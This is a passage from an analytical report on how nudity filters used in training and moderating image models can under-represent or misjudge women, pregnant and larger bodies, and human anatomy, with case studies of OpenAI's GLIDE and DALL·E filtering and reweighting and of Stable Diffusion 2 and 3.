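These verdicts differ in meaning. Google's tool rates "adult" and "racy" content separately. Google Cloud says the adult rating is meant to separate pornography from everything else, and that people in swimsuits should rate as "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The racy category is far broader. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* quotes a definition from Google that includes skimpy clothing and "close-ups of sensitive body areas", which would cover many pictures of breast examinations. A developer who filters on the racy rating will lose far more harmless material than one who filters on the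 adult rating. Microsoft's verdict is harder to defend, because a demonstration of a medical examination is not sexual under any ordinary definition.

Google responded that it was continuing to improve its classifiers. Amazon said its service only labels what it detects and leaves the judgement to human moderators. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company's initial results did not suggest a disproportionately higher rate of false positives for women. The Guardian's article does not provide enough evidence to check her claim, because it reports scores for individual pictures rather than error rates across the hundreds that the journalists tested.

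Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, suggested that straight men had probably labelled the training pictures, and that they might see a man exercising as fit but a woman exercising as racy. Her explanation is plausible, but the article doesn't include the information about the labellers needed to test it.

The journalists also posted the two underwear photographs on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the picture of the women got eight views and the picture of the men got 655. The Guardian took this as a sign that an algorithm had suppressed the women's picture, but two posts are too few to rule out other causes of the gap.

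### Pregnant and larger bodies

The evidence on pregnancy comes from a handful of pictures tested by the Guardian. Google's tool rated a photograph of a pregnant belly as "very likely to contain racy content", and Microsoft's classified it as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence. The tools also rated some pictures by Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding, as racy, nude or explicitly sexual. The article does not compare pregnant bellies with other bare bellies, so the tools may have reacted only to the bare skin. In that case, pregnant women would be affected mainly because photographers often show the belly uncovered.

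The evidence on body size is even weaker. Plus-size social media users have complained for years that platforms remove their pictures while leaving up similar pictures of thinner women. BuzzFeed News' *Influencers Say Instagram Is Biased Against Plus-Size Bodies* gives several examples, including the singer Lizzo's complaint that TikTok had taken down a video of her in a bikini. The article also acknowledges that no hard data show that platforms flag plus-size people more often.

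Mathieu Lemay, an AI consultant, told BuzzFeed News that a picture of a larger person may contain more skin pixels. Suppose two women in bikinis stand at the same distance from the camera in separate pictures. The smaller woman fills 20% of her picture and the larger fills 28%, and 70% of the area each woman fills is bare skin. Skin then covers 14% of the first picture and 19.6% of the second, so a rule that flags pictures with more than 18% skin would flag only the picture of the larger woman.

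A program can avoid this by measuring skin as a share of the person. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses such a measure for generated pictures:

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothes + hair)

Each term is an area in pixels. The numerator excludes the face so that portraits do not score high. In the example, both women score 0.7. Clothes could still make their scores differ. The larger woman's score would rise to about 0.79 if her bikini, face and hair covered only 60,000 pixels, as the smaller woman's do.

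This explanation fits programs that count skin, but most current classifiers are neural networks, which may also respond to other features. Lemay suggested that a network trained on few pictures of larger people may confuse a larger body in a bikini with a smaller naked one. Facebook, which owns Instagram, replied that it does not train its software to remove content because of a person's size, but a classifier can make more mistakes with larger bodies without anyone intending it.

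Written rules can also cause the removals, as can the human moderators who review some pictures and the hostile users who report them. In 2020, Instagram repeatedly took down photographs of the plus-size model Nyome Nicholas-Williams with an arm wrapped around her breasts, saying they broke its policy. Bains reports in *Instagram Just Updated its Nudity Policy Thanks to a Plus-Size Model* that the company changed the policy after Nicholas-Williams and others complained. A better classifier would not have helped if it enforced the old policy.

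No published audit seems to have measured how a nudity classifier's false positive rate varies with body size. A test would need to run the classifier on photographs of people of different sizes in the same clothes and pose, all taken from the same distance, and then run it again after cropping the photographs so that each person fills the same share of the picture. If the difference in false positive rates disappeared after cropping, the likely cause would be the amount of skin in the frame.

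### How OpenAI built DALL·E 3's output check

OpenAI trained DALL·E 3's output classifier on images it had first labelled by their prompts and then relabelled with a Microsoft service that scores how racy an image looks. The service also gives yes-or-no labels, but OpenAI found those unreliable and set its own threshold. To choose it, staff ranked the images by score and checked 1,024 from across the ranking by hand.

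To train the classifier to detect small offensive areas, OpenAI took 100,000 harmless pictures and covered 20% of each with a piece of a racy one. It also made copies in which the pasted piece was harmless, because otherwise the classifier could have learned to detect the pasting instead of the content.

The error figures show how each change affected the classifier. The main test measured both kinds of error, while the "alpha" test and a set of 64 difficult pictures measured only recall:

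| Version of the classifier | Recall, main test | False positive rate, main test | Recall, alpha test | Recall, 64 difficult pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.9% | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 87.6% | 16.9% | 83.0% | 10.9% |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's service | 87.4% | 9.6% | 89.8% | 37.5% |
| More cleaned data | 88.2% | 10.6% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Pasted patches | 88.1% | 10.4% | 92.5% | 64.1% |
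| Three overlapping crops | 88.1% | 10.4% | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Cleaning the labels did more than any other step to stop the classifier from flagging harmless pictures. It cut the false positive rate from 16.9% to 9.6% and barely changed recall on the main test. It also helped the classifier catch more racy pictures on the other two tests.

The same step may have passed on a gender bias. If Microsoft's service scored harmless pictures of women too high, as it appeared to in the Guardian's tests, some of those pictures would have been labeled "racy" in the training data, and OpenAI's classifier would have learned to flag similar ones. The manual check could make the labels stricter or looser overall, but a single threshold cannot correct scores that are too high for women and about right for men.

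The patch training could have added to the problem. OpenAI used an earlier version of its classifier to select the pictures, keeping racy ones with high scores and harmless ones with low scores. If that version gave high scores to harmless pictures of women in swimwear, the harmless group would have included few of them.

OpenAI does not report its error figures separately for women and men, so nobody outside the company can tell whether any of this happened. The overall drop in false positives may well have helped women too, even if the classifier still flagged them more often than men. Researchers could find out by running the finished classifier on matched pictures of women and men.

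### Classifiers that follow written rules

Some newer filters use a vision-language model, which takes a picture and written instructions and replies in words. A developer can write a rule describing what is forbidden and ask the model whether the picture breaks it. The developer can change the rule without retraining the model, for example to add an exception for breast examinations.

The model may not follow the rule exactly, because its training has already shaped what it classifies as unsafe. Qu and colleagues tried three instructions. The first only asked the model to classify the picture, the second added definitions of the forbidden content, and the third told the model to forget its own definition and use the new one. OpenAI's GPT-4V performed best of the eight classifiers they tested, five of which were conventional. The human annotators' agreement on the test labels was 0.47, on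 a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so some of the classifiers' "errors" are on pictures that people also disagree about.

Vision-language models also fail in ways that older classifiers do not. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that these models tend to describe the scene as a whole and miss small details, and that they sometimes decline to judge a sexual picture. The researchers' system enlarges parts of the picture, asks the model for several descriptions, and has a language model compare these with the rule.

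Some models are much stricter than others. In one comparison in *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), GPT-4o classified 95.4% of the pictures correctly and Gemini 1.5 Flash 95.2%. OpenAI's dedicated moderation model flagged no harmless pictures but missed many of the sexual ones.

*Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) compared how vision-language models treated women and men in annotated photographs from GCC, the collection in which LAION's classifier had flagged 18.5% of the women. Two of the models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. Models that reasoned about their decisions were not consistently less biased, but reviewers could check their written explanations. Replacing an older classifier with one of these models may therefore shrink, preserve or reverse the gender gap, and a developer would have to test the particular model to find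 out.

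## Women in models trained on filtered data

OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2 provides the most direct evidence that filtering sexual images can change how often women appear. In 2022, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, to check whether its filters for sexual and violent images worked. Both versions had the same settings, but one was trained on the full set of captioned images and the other only on those that passed the filters. The filtered model generally produced less explicit material on request, as intended. For some prompts, it also generated more men and fewer women.

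### The two GLIDE models

OpenAI had designed the filters to miss as little as possible. Staff set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch nearly every sexual or violent image, then labelled the pictures it flagged, most of which were harmless. Retraining on these labels reduced the false positives. To find what the classifier missed, the company trained hundreds of versions of it on different portions of the labelled data, identified the sexual or violent pictures they often missed, and searched the full collection for similar ones to label. The final filters still removed about 5% of the collection, mostly pictures that broke no rules.

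For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, which OpenAI attributed mostly to the training data. The filtered model produced images of almost only men.

To measure the change, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. The filters examined only the images, so these drops resulted from which images they removed.

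If the collection had started with 100 captions containing "woman" for every 100 containing "man", filtering would have left 86 and 94, and women's share would have fallen from 50% to 47.8% (86/180). The result is the same whether OpenAI measured frequency as a raw count or as a share of all captions, because the ratio stays 86 to 94.

These figures show the combined effect of the sexual-content and violence filters. Pictures of wars and fights may well show more men than women. If so, the violence filter would have hidden part of the sexual-content filter's effect. OpenAI did not publish separate counts, so nobody outside the company can check this.

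OpenAI suggested two reasons for the gap. The collection may have shown women in sexualized settings more often than men, and the classifier may have been biased despite the company's efforts to prevent this. The word counts fit either explanation. Since most of the removed pictures were harmless, classifier mistakes probably caused much of the gap, but someone would have to sort a sample of those pictures by gender and content to find out how much.

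### Why the average loss cannot explain the CEO pictures

A fall from 50% to 47.8% is far too small to make a mixed group of executives almost entirely male. Suppose 40% of the CEO pictures in the original collection showed women. If the filters removed 14% of those and 6% of the pictures of male CEOs, women's share would fall to 38%. To bring that share down to 5%, the filters would have had to remove about 93% of the pictures of female CEOs.

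The filters may have removed a larger share of pictures of women in business than of other pictures of women. Some stock photographs of businesswomen are posed to look alluring, and a classifier can react to a woman's face alone, as LAION's seemed to do. But a 93% loss would be extraordinary when the loss across all captions containing the word "woman" was 14%. More likely, something magnified a smaller loss.

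One candidate is guidance, the technique in which a generator makes each prediction with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. *GLIDE* (2021), the paper that introduced the generator, reports that guidance amplified the model's biases. A simplified formula gives an idea of how much:

odds in the pictures = (odds for the prompt)^s / (odds without a prompt)^(s − 1)

The odds are the number of women divided by the number of men, and s is the guidance scale, which is 1 when the program exaggerates nothing. The formula classifies each picture only as "woman" or "man" and leaves out everything else in it. The table applies the formula to the invented CEO pictures with a scale of 3, which *GLIDE* used for pictures that people were asked to compare. The table also assumes that the whole collection began with equal numbers of women and men.

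| Invented case | Women among CEO pictures in the training data | Women among generated CEOs |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 40% | 23% |
| Average losses (14% of women, 6% of men) | 38% | 21% |
| Half of female CEOs removed, 6% of male CEOs | 26% | 5% |

Guidance magnifies a loss of women concentrated among CEOs, because that loss mainly affects the model's prediction with the prompt. The filters would then have needed to remove about half the female CEOs to produce a nearly all-male result, which is still a lot but much less than 93%. Guidance does not magnify a loss that is the same for every subject, because that loss shifts the predictions with and without the prompt together.

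This explanation is plausible but untested. OpenAI did not report which guidance scale it used for the two models. The bias tests in *GLIDE* also used a different model, a small one meant for public release and trained on pictures without people. It produced more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys". *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) tests ways to keep women and men balanced in pictures of occupations as the guidance scale changes.

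Chance could also have exaggerated the CEO result. OpenAI did not say how many pictures it compared. If a model draws a woman one time in five, more than a third of its ten-picture sets will contain one woman or none. OpenAI also did not report retraining the model from a different random start, and it may have chosen "a ceo" as its example because the change was so large. The word counts are much stronger evidence that the filters removed proportionally more pictures of women, because they cover a collection of hundreds of millions of captions.

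### Reweighting

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting, which gives some of the remaining images more influence during training. Its example was a hypothetical dataset of half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, leaving two cats for every dog. If each remaining dog image then counts twice in training, the model learns as though the numbers were still equal.

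In a real collection, nobody can list every subject that a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered collections, and had it predict which collection each picture came from. The prediction gives the weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

Each P is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the image came from that collection. If the probability for "unfiltered" is 0.8, the probability for "filtered" is 0.2 and the weight is 4. Such images make up four times as large a share of the unfiltered collection as of the filtered one, so each one left after filtering counts four times.

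The same formula works for the cats and dogs. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered collection and a third of the filtered one, so the probability that a dog picture is from the unfiltered collection is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6. Its weight is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The weight for a cat picture is 0.75. If the filter left 50 cats and 25 dogs, each group would have a total weight of 37.5.

The method fails if the classifier is too accurate. A perfect classifier would distinguish every image the filter keeps from every image it removes. With 5% of the collection removed, every remaining image would get the same weight, 0.95, and the weighting would have no effect. The classifier has to be imprecise enough to treat a remaining photograph of a woman on a beach as similar to many of the removed ones. OpenAI used a deliberately simple classifier, a single layer on top of a small CLIP model.

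In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) had developed a similar method for face generators. They took a large biased collection of pictures and a smaller, more representative one, and weighted the pictures in the large collection so that it resembled the small one. Neither collection needed gender labels. Averaged over their tests, the method reduced bias by up to 34.6% compared with simpler approaches with similar picture quality.

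OpenAI aimed more modestly to match its own unfiltered data. Even perfect weights would therefore only restore the original proportions, in which most CEOs were men. The company said that correcting the bias already in the data was a separate and harder problem.

After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had looked biased. OpenAI did not report how many women and men appeared in the images from this test, but it did repeat the caption word count, multiplying each caption by its picture's weight. The fall in "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and the 6% fall in "man" became a 1% rise. (OpenAI's post names the two words in the opposite order here, which appears to be a slip.) If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would make up 49.5% of their combined total with the weights, compared with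 47.8% without them.

The word count is a reasonably independent test of the weights, because the classifier that produced the weights had only seen images. Most of the other words that OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequency. But the word count only measures the training data. The evidence that the generated pictures improved comes from examples that OpenAI chose because they looked biased, and some of those would probably have looked less extreme in a second batch even without the weights.

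The released product still showed bias in its pictures of CEOs. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reports that the examples for "CEO" in OpenAI's preview document for DALL·E 2 showed only white-looking men in suits. OpenAI later added a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were then 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. Because that figure records users' impressions and the technique works on the whole system, it doesn't measure how well reweighting had worked.

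### What the weights cannot restore

Reweighting cannot bring back a subject that has disappeared from the data. The method of Choi and colleagues assumes that every kind of picture in the reference collection also occurs in the biased one. A nudity filter breaks this assumption by design because it removes everything above its threshold. If it removes every photograph of breastfeeding, none remain to be given more weight. In an extreme case, OpenAI filtered people out of the training data for the small GLIDE model, and testers could not get it to produce a recognisable human.

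Weighting creates a different problem when only a few pictures of a subject remain. If one breastfeeding photograph in a hundred is left, a weight of 100 restores the original proportion, but the model learns the subject from the same few women over and over. It may then copy those photographs instead of learning what breastfeeding generally looks like. OpenAI found that the training pictures its models had reproduced all had many near-duplicates in the data. The company did not report whether high weights also cause copying, but giving a picture a high weight is similar to repeating it.

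The remaining pictures may also differ from those the filter removed. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of women on beaches, 60 in swimsuits and 40 in coats, and a filter removes 50 of the swimsuit pictures. Giving each remaining picture a weight of 2 brings the total back to 100, but only 20% of the women now wear swimsuits, down from 60%. The number of women is restored, but the model still learns that women on beaches mostly wear coats. A classifier that could tell the two outfits apart would restore the original balance by giving the swimsuit pictures a weight of 6 and the others a weight of 1, but 10 photographs would then count as 60.

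Reweighting could also undo some of the filter's protection. A sexual picture that the filter misses resembles the ones it removed, so the classifier is likely to give it a high weight. Friedrich and colleagues tested something similar by repeating the same 96,000 unsafe pictures in their training data. As the unsafe share of the data rose from 1.2% to 5%, the unsafe share of the model's output rose from 20.6% to 25.5%, on a test made up mostly of prompts meant to provoke unsafe pictures.

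Extra training can make a filtered model produce more unsafe pictures, even when all the new training pictures are safe. The same researchers took a model trained on fully filtered data and trained it further on about 3,000 attractive, harmless pictures. Its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suspect the model had become better at drawing realistic pictures of every kind. OpenAI's weights may not have had this effect, since its filtered model continued training on a much larger and more ordinary collection. Still, a developer who repairs a filtered model with extra training should test again whether it produces sexual pictures.

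### DALL·E 3's looser filter

For DALL·E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important categories, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. The company called relaxing the broad filters lowering the threshold, meaning that they removed fewer images. Stable Diffusion's developers had loosened their nudity filter in 2022.

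OpenAI said it made the change to get more training data and to reduce the bias against generating women, who were overrepresented among the pictures that the old filters removed. It again said that sexualized web pictures and a biased classifier may have caused this overrepresentation.

A looser filter has an advantage over reweighting because it keeps more photographs of swimmers and dancers. The model trains on more of these pictures, so the few that would pass a stricter filter don't need extra weight. But a looser filter also keeps more suggestive pictures. This may be one reason early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes sexualized people, especially women, without being prompted to, although OpenAI did not test the connection.

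OpenAI published no word counts for the new filter and no comparison between models trained with the old and new versions, so it is unclear how many more pictures of women the new filter kept in the training data, or whether the change led DALL·E 3 to generate more images of women.

OpenAI reported that the people DALL·E 3 drew in an early trial tended to be "primarily white, young, and female", and that this default resembled DALL·E 2's. Because DALL·E 2 was trained on more strictly filtered data, this complicates any simple claim that filtered models show few women.

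The trial's result is consistent with the GLIDE experiment, because a filter can reduce how often a model depicts women and still leave them in the majority. For example, women might appear in 65% of an unfiltered model's pictures of people and 60% of a filtered model's. The trial also recorded pictures that users had requested, and some users may have asked for women.

Later figures from OpenAI point the other way. For OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company tested DALL·E 3 and its successor, 4o image generation, on prompts that left gender open, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor":

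| Prompts for | Generator | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | DALL·E 3 | 86% | 14% |
| One person | 4o image generation | 79% | 21% |
| A group | DALL·E 3 | 61% | 35% |
| A group | 4o image generation | 56% | 44% |

OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times. DALL·E 3 showed more than one gender across those runs for only 35% of the single-person prompts.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the conflict between the two descriptions. The 2025 test included occupations, for which many generators favour men. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared generated pictures with the American workforce and found that models almost always exaggerated the male majority in mostly male jobs. In mostly female jobs, Stable Diffusion models more often reduced the female majority, while Flux models more often increased it. The same generator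 can therefore show too many women for some prompts and too few for others. After the early trial, OpenAI had also instructed ChatGPT to specify more diverse people when rewriting prompts, which makes the 86% figure more surprising.

Neither description isolates the effect of the filter, because OpenAI did not test an unfiltered DALL·E 3 for comparison. OpenAI's more recent *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) report no figures on the gender or race of the people the systems draw. The 2.5 card confirms that OpenAI still uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive material in the training data.

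### Mothers in collections without children

Filters that target something other than sexual content can also change how a model depicts women. Creţu and colleagues removed pictures of children from two collections of captioned images, and models trained on the remaining images drew mothers who looked older. This is likely because the filter removed photographs of mothers with young children, while photographs of mothers alone or with grown-up children remained. Even an error-free child detector would have removed the same family photographs, since the filter was meant to remove any picture with a child in it.

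The researchers found that the effect of filtering on pictures of playgrounds depended on the original collection. LAION-Face contains only pictures in which software has detected a face, and the people in playgrounds are usually children. Filtering out children probably removed most of its playgrounds, and the filtered model had more trouble drawing one. In the other collection, CC3M, 58.1% of the pictures had no people in them, which was enough for the model to still learn what a playground looks like.

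The filtered models produced an adult woman for the prompt "woman" at least as easily as the unfiltered ones, and in some cases they produced a mother for "mother" more easily. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a picture of a mother without children may be simpler to learn. A test that only checked whether the model could still draw a mother would therefore have shown no damage, or even an improvement.

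The more precise child detectors, which also missed slightly more children, had mixed results. On LAION-Face, they eliminated two side effects, the older mothers and the painting-like women, which suggests that wrongly removing some pictures had contributed to both. On CC3M, they led to fewer playgrounds and more painting-like mothers, changes that the first filter had not caused. The researchers do not explain why. The two detectors probably made different mistakes and so removed different pictures, but chance may also have contributed, because each model generated only 50 pictures per prompt.

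The researchers also noticed that the filtered models drew more mothers with head coverings. They did not measure this, so it is only a lead for further study.

They expect larger collections to solve some of these problems. A collection of billions of pictures would probably still contain plenty of playgrounds after filtering, so the model could learn to draw them. But if the filter removes a larger share of the pictures of young mothers than of older ones, the mothers in the remaining pictures will be older on average, however large the collection is. Likewise, if a nudity filter removes a larger share of the pictures of women in swimwear than of women in office clothes, a larger collection will give the model more pictures of women to learn from but leave the proportions skewed.

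### An experiment that could still answer the question

Friedrich and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled recent study of filtering. They used four classifiers to estimate how many of 10,000 pictures from each model were unsafe, but did not measure who appears in the pictures.

Removing the 1.2% of training pictures that one classifier considered unsafe reduced unsafe output from 22.8% to 18.3% on prompts written to provoke it. On ordinary prompts, unsafe output stayed at about 1% with or without the filter. The filter therefore protects mainly against people who are trying to produce forbidden pictures. The side effect of OpenAI's filtering, by contrast, appeared with an ordinary prompt, "a ceo". Women can also benefit from the protection, because they are often the targets of deliberate misuse.

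A stricter filter removed many more pictures but brought a smaller gain. The researchers also trained a model only on pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe, which meant discarding another 14.7% of the collection. Unsafe output on the full test fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Most of the extra removals came from one classifier that was much stricter than the others. If it was also stricter with pictures of women, this filter could have considerably changed the balance of women and men in the collection, but the researchers did not count how many of each were in the discarded pictures.

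Other researchers could now study how filtering changes the depiction of women without training a new model, because Friedrich and colleagues have released their models, generated pictures and safety labels for research. The most useful comparison would be between the model trained on pictures that one classifier passed and the model trained on those that all four passed, because their training sets differ by more than a million pictures. Researchers could generate several thousand pictures with each model, using prompts such as "a ceo", "a dancer" and "a person on a beach", and have people count the women and note what they are wearing.

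Those two models were trained on pictures from other image generators, mainly FLUX and Midjourney, so the data already contained any bias in how those generators depict women. A gap between the two models would still show that a stricter filter can change who appears, but the gap might be larger or smaller if the models were trained on real photographs.

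## Human anatomy in Stable Diffusion after filtering

A filter that removes many pictures of people could also leave a model worse at drawing the human body. Users of Stable Diffusion blamed nudity filtering for badly drawn people after the British company Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022, and again after it released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. Stability AI partly agreed the first time. The second time, it said that some body poses had been too rare in the training data, but it did not explain why.

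### Version 2.0 and the 0.1 threshold

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 from scratch on part of LAION-5B. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company filtered the images using LAION's nudity classifier with a threshold of 0.1, which it called conservative, and kept only those that scored at least 4.5 from a program that rates how attractive pictures look.

The nudity scores run from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). With a threshold of 0.1, the filter removes a beach photograph that scores 0.3, even though the classifier rates it closer to safe than to unsafe. With a threshold of 0.98, the filter keeps a picture that scores 0.95 and removes only images that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe.

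The 2024 audit by Leu and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.7, this classifier wrongly flagged women far more often than men. A threshold of 0.1 would remove every photograph flagged in the audit and probably many more. The audit did not test 0.1, so the gap between women and men could be wider or narrower at that threshold.

Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users therefore had to work harder to get good pictures of people, while pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. Stability AI did not say how many people the filter had removed, or how many of them were women.

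A filter can remove a large share of the pictures of people while removing only a small share of the collection. When Ziv and Sharif used LAION's scores to filter LAION-Pop, a selected part of LAION-5B, more than 90% of the images scored below 0.2, so a cutoff at 0.2 would remove less than 10% of them. If a filter removed 10% of a collection in which 40% of the pictures show people, and every removed picture showed a person, it would remove a quarter of the pictures of people. The actual loss for version 2.0 could be higher or lower, since its threshold was stricter and its collection was different.

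Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers for the image model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* describes the switch from OpenAI's CLIP to OpenCLIP, which LAION trained on different data. Prompts that worked well with version 1 often stopped working. Comparing people drawn by the two versions therefore measures the combined effects of the new encoder and the filter.

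Users had trouble telling the two causes apart. When popular artists' names stopped having an effect, some users concluded that Stability AI had deleted the artists' work. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied this and attributed the change to the encoder, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

### Why Stability AI filtered

Mostaque's main reason was child protection. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote to users. A model that has learned to draw both children and nudity may be able to combine them, and Stability AI couldn't control downloaded copies, so it had to leave out one subject or the other.

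His case became stronger after investigators found more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a discovery reported in 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*.

Many users called the filter censorship. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community that makes sexual images, argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing certain subjects. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology* (Meyer, 2022) reported similar accusations and noticeably better image quality overall. Mostaque replied that users could train sexual content back into their own copies, and that no critic had given him a good reason to release a model that contained both children and sexual images.

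The filter seems to have reduced sexual use of the model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares the number of search results for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" across versions of Stable Diffusion. There were more than 179,000 for version 1, more than 300,000 for SDXL, a larger model from July 2023, and only 128 for version 2. Version 2 was also unpopular for other reasons, such as the loss of artists' styles, so the filter cannot account for the whole difference. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that version 2.0 could still generate nudity even with the filter.

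### What version 2.1 changed

Stability AI released version 2.1 within weeks, after training version 2.0 further with a looser filter. The model that draws 768-pixel images had 55,000 more training steps at a threshold of 0.1, then 155,000 at 0.98, according to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*. (Each step updates the model using one batch of images.) The 512-pixel model had 220,000 more steps, all at 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*.

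The looser filter applied to only about 8% of the 768-pixel model's training steps and 14% of the 512-pixel model's, counting from the start of version 2.0.

Stability AI said the new filter made fewer false positives and that version 2.1 had "improved anatomy and hands". A fairly short period of training on the restored pictures may have repaired some of the damage, but the company also listed more data and more training among the differences, and either could have improved the hands. Isolating the effect of the filter change would have required training a second copy of the model for the same 155,000 steps with the threshold still at 0.1.

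The announcement contains no count of badly drawn bodies before and after the change. The prompt for its sample portrait included instructions to avoid "poorly drawn hands" and anything "deformed", so the portrait doesn't show how well the model drew people without those instructions.

### Why a nudity filter might harm clothed bodies

There are two arguments for a link between nudity filters and bad anatomy. The first is that models learn how bodies work from nudes. Clothes hide the places where limbs join the torso, and a model uses many of the same parameters to draw clothed and unclothed people. Justin Maier, the head of Civitai, a site where users share image models, made this argument about SDXL, saying that "fingers look funny now" because Stability AI had left penises out of the training data.

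The other argument is that a strict classifier also mistakenly removes pictures of swimmers, dancers and people lying on beaches or beds, which show bare limbs and unusual poses. A model trained without these pictures would have far fewer examples of such poses to learn from, even if nudes did not help it learn anatomy.

The history of version 2 supports the argument about mistakes more directly, because Stability AI reported that its filter had removed many images of people and that anatomy improved after the company reduced false positives. It doesn't rule out the argument about nudes, because a threshold of 0.98 also lets through any nude that the classifier scores below 0.98. Version 2.1 was therefore probably trained on more images of nudes as well as more images of swimmers.

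Outsiders can't establish whether SDXL was trained on sexual images without seeing its training data. Maier said that Stability AI had filtered out adult content and that the model's depictions of bodies had got worse, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* concludes that the company appears to have gone back to training on sexual images. SDXL's technical report gave no details. The many sexual search results for SDXL don't settle the question either, because users could have trained the model further to produce sexual images.

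### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024 and promised realistic hands and faces in *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*. Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans* reported that users soon posted images of people with three legs and with arms that merged into their legs.

Many of the failures involved people lying down. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* shows a person lying on grass and a woman lying on a beach, and quotes a user who got monstrous results from "photograph of a person napping in a living room". Another user reported one decent picture in 20 attempts. These reports show that the problem was real and easy to reproduce. But nobody can work out an error rate from them, because users posted the worst pictures for being funny.

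Users quickly blamed filtering, and so did Maier, who thought Stability AI was protecting itself from liability. 404 Media's reporter could not confirm this explanation, and the company did not answer a request for comment. Techzine suggested that version 3 had the same problem as version 2.0 and that a stricter filter had made it more visible, but there is no public evidence that version 3's filter was stricter.

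Three months earlier, the developers had described their filtering in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that they had used nudity classifiers to remove explicit images, and had also removed near-duplicates and images with low aesthetic scores. They did not name the classifiers, give a threshold or say how many images each filter removed.

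A few weeks after the release, Stability AI gave a partial explanation in its *License Update*, saying the problems were "mainly related to body poses and words" that the model had seen too rarely in training. A nudity filter could make a pose rarer, but so could the other two filters or the fact that people usually stand or sit for photographs.

It is also unclear whether a nudity filter alone could make pictures of people lying down rare enough to cause such failures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* model card puts the main training set at one billion images. If 30% of the original pictures showed people and 2% of those people were lying down, there would have been six million such pictures. Removing 40% of them would leave 3.6 million, which seems plenty for learning a common pose. The real numbers are unknown, but if six million is roughly right, either the filter removed nearly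 all such pictures or something else made the problem worse.

### Other possible causes

The model's size is one possible explanation. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has two billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, while the largest version has eight billion. Esser and colleagues tested models of several sizes on prompts specifying objects, numbers, colours and positions. A two-billion-parameter design scored 0.62 out of 1 and the eight-billion one 0.68. The developers had filtered the data before training at this scale, so a difference in filtering is unlikely to explain that gap. But the test did not measure whether limbs were drawn correctly, and such a small difference in scores does little to explain errors as severe as people with three legs.

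Hanno Basse, Stability AI's chief technology officer, later attributed the problem to several choices about the model and its data that had suited the eight-billion-parameter version but not the smaller one, according to VentureBeat's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 debuts as Stability AI aims to improve open models*. A smaller model might, for example, need more pictures of an unusual pose to learn it equally well. In that case, filtering could have contributed to the problem without being enough to cause it.

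Captions are another possible cause, especially since Stability AI mentioned rare words as well as rare poses. Esser and colleagues replaced half of the original captions with AI-written ones, keeping the rest because a model trained only on AI-written captions might forget subjects that the captioning model couldn't recognize. If the AI-written captions seldom included the fact that a person was lying down, the image model would have had fewer examples linking the words to the pose, even if many suitable pictures remained.

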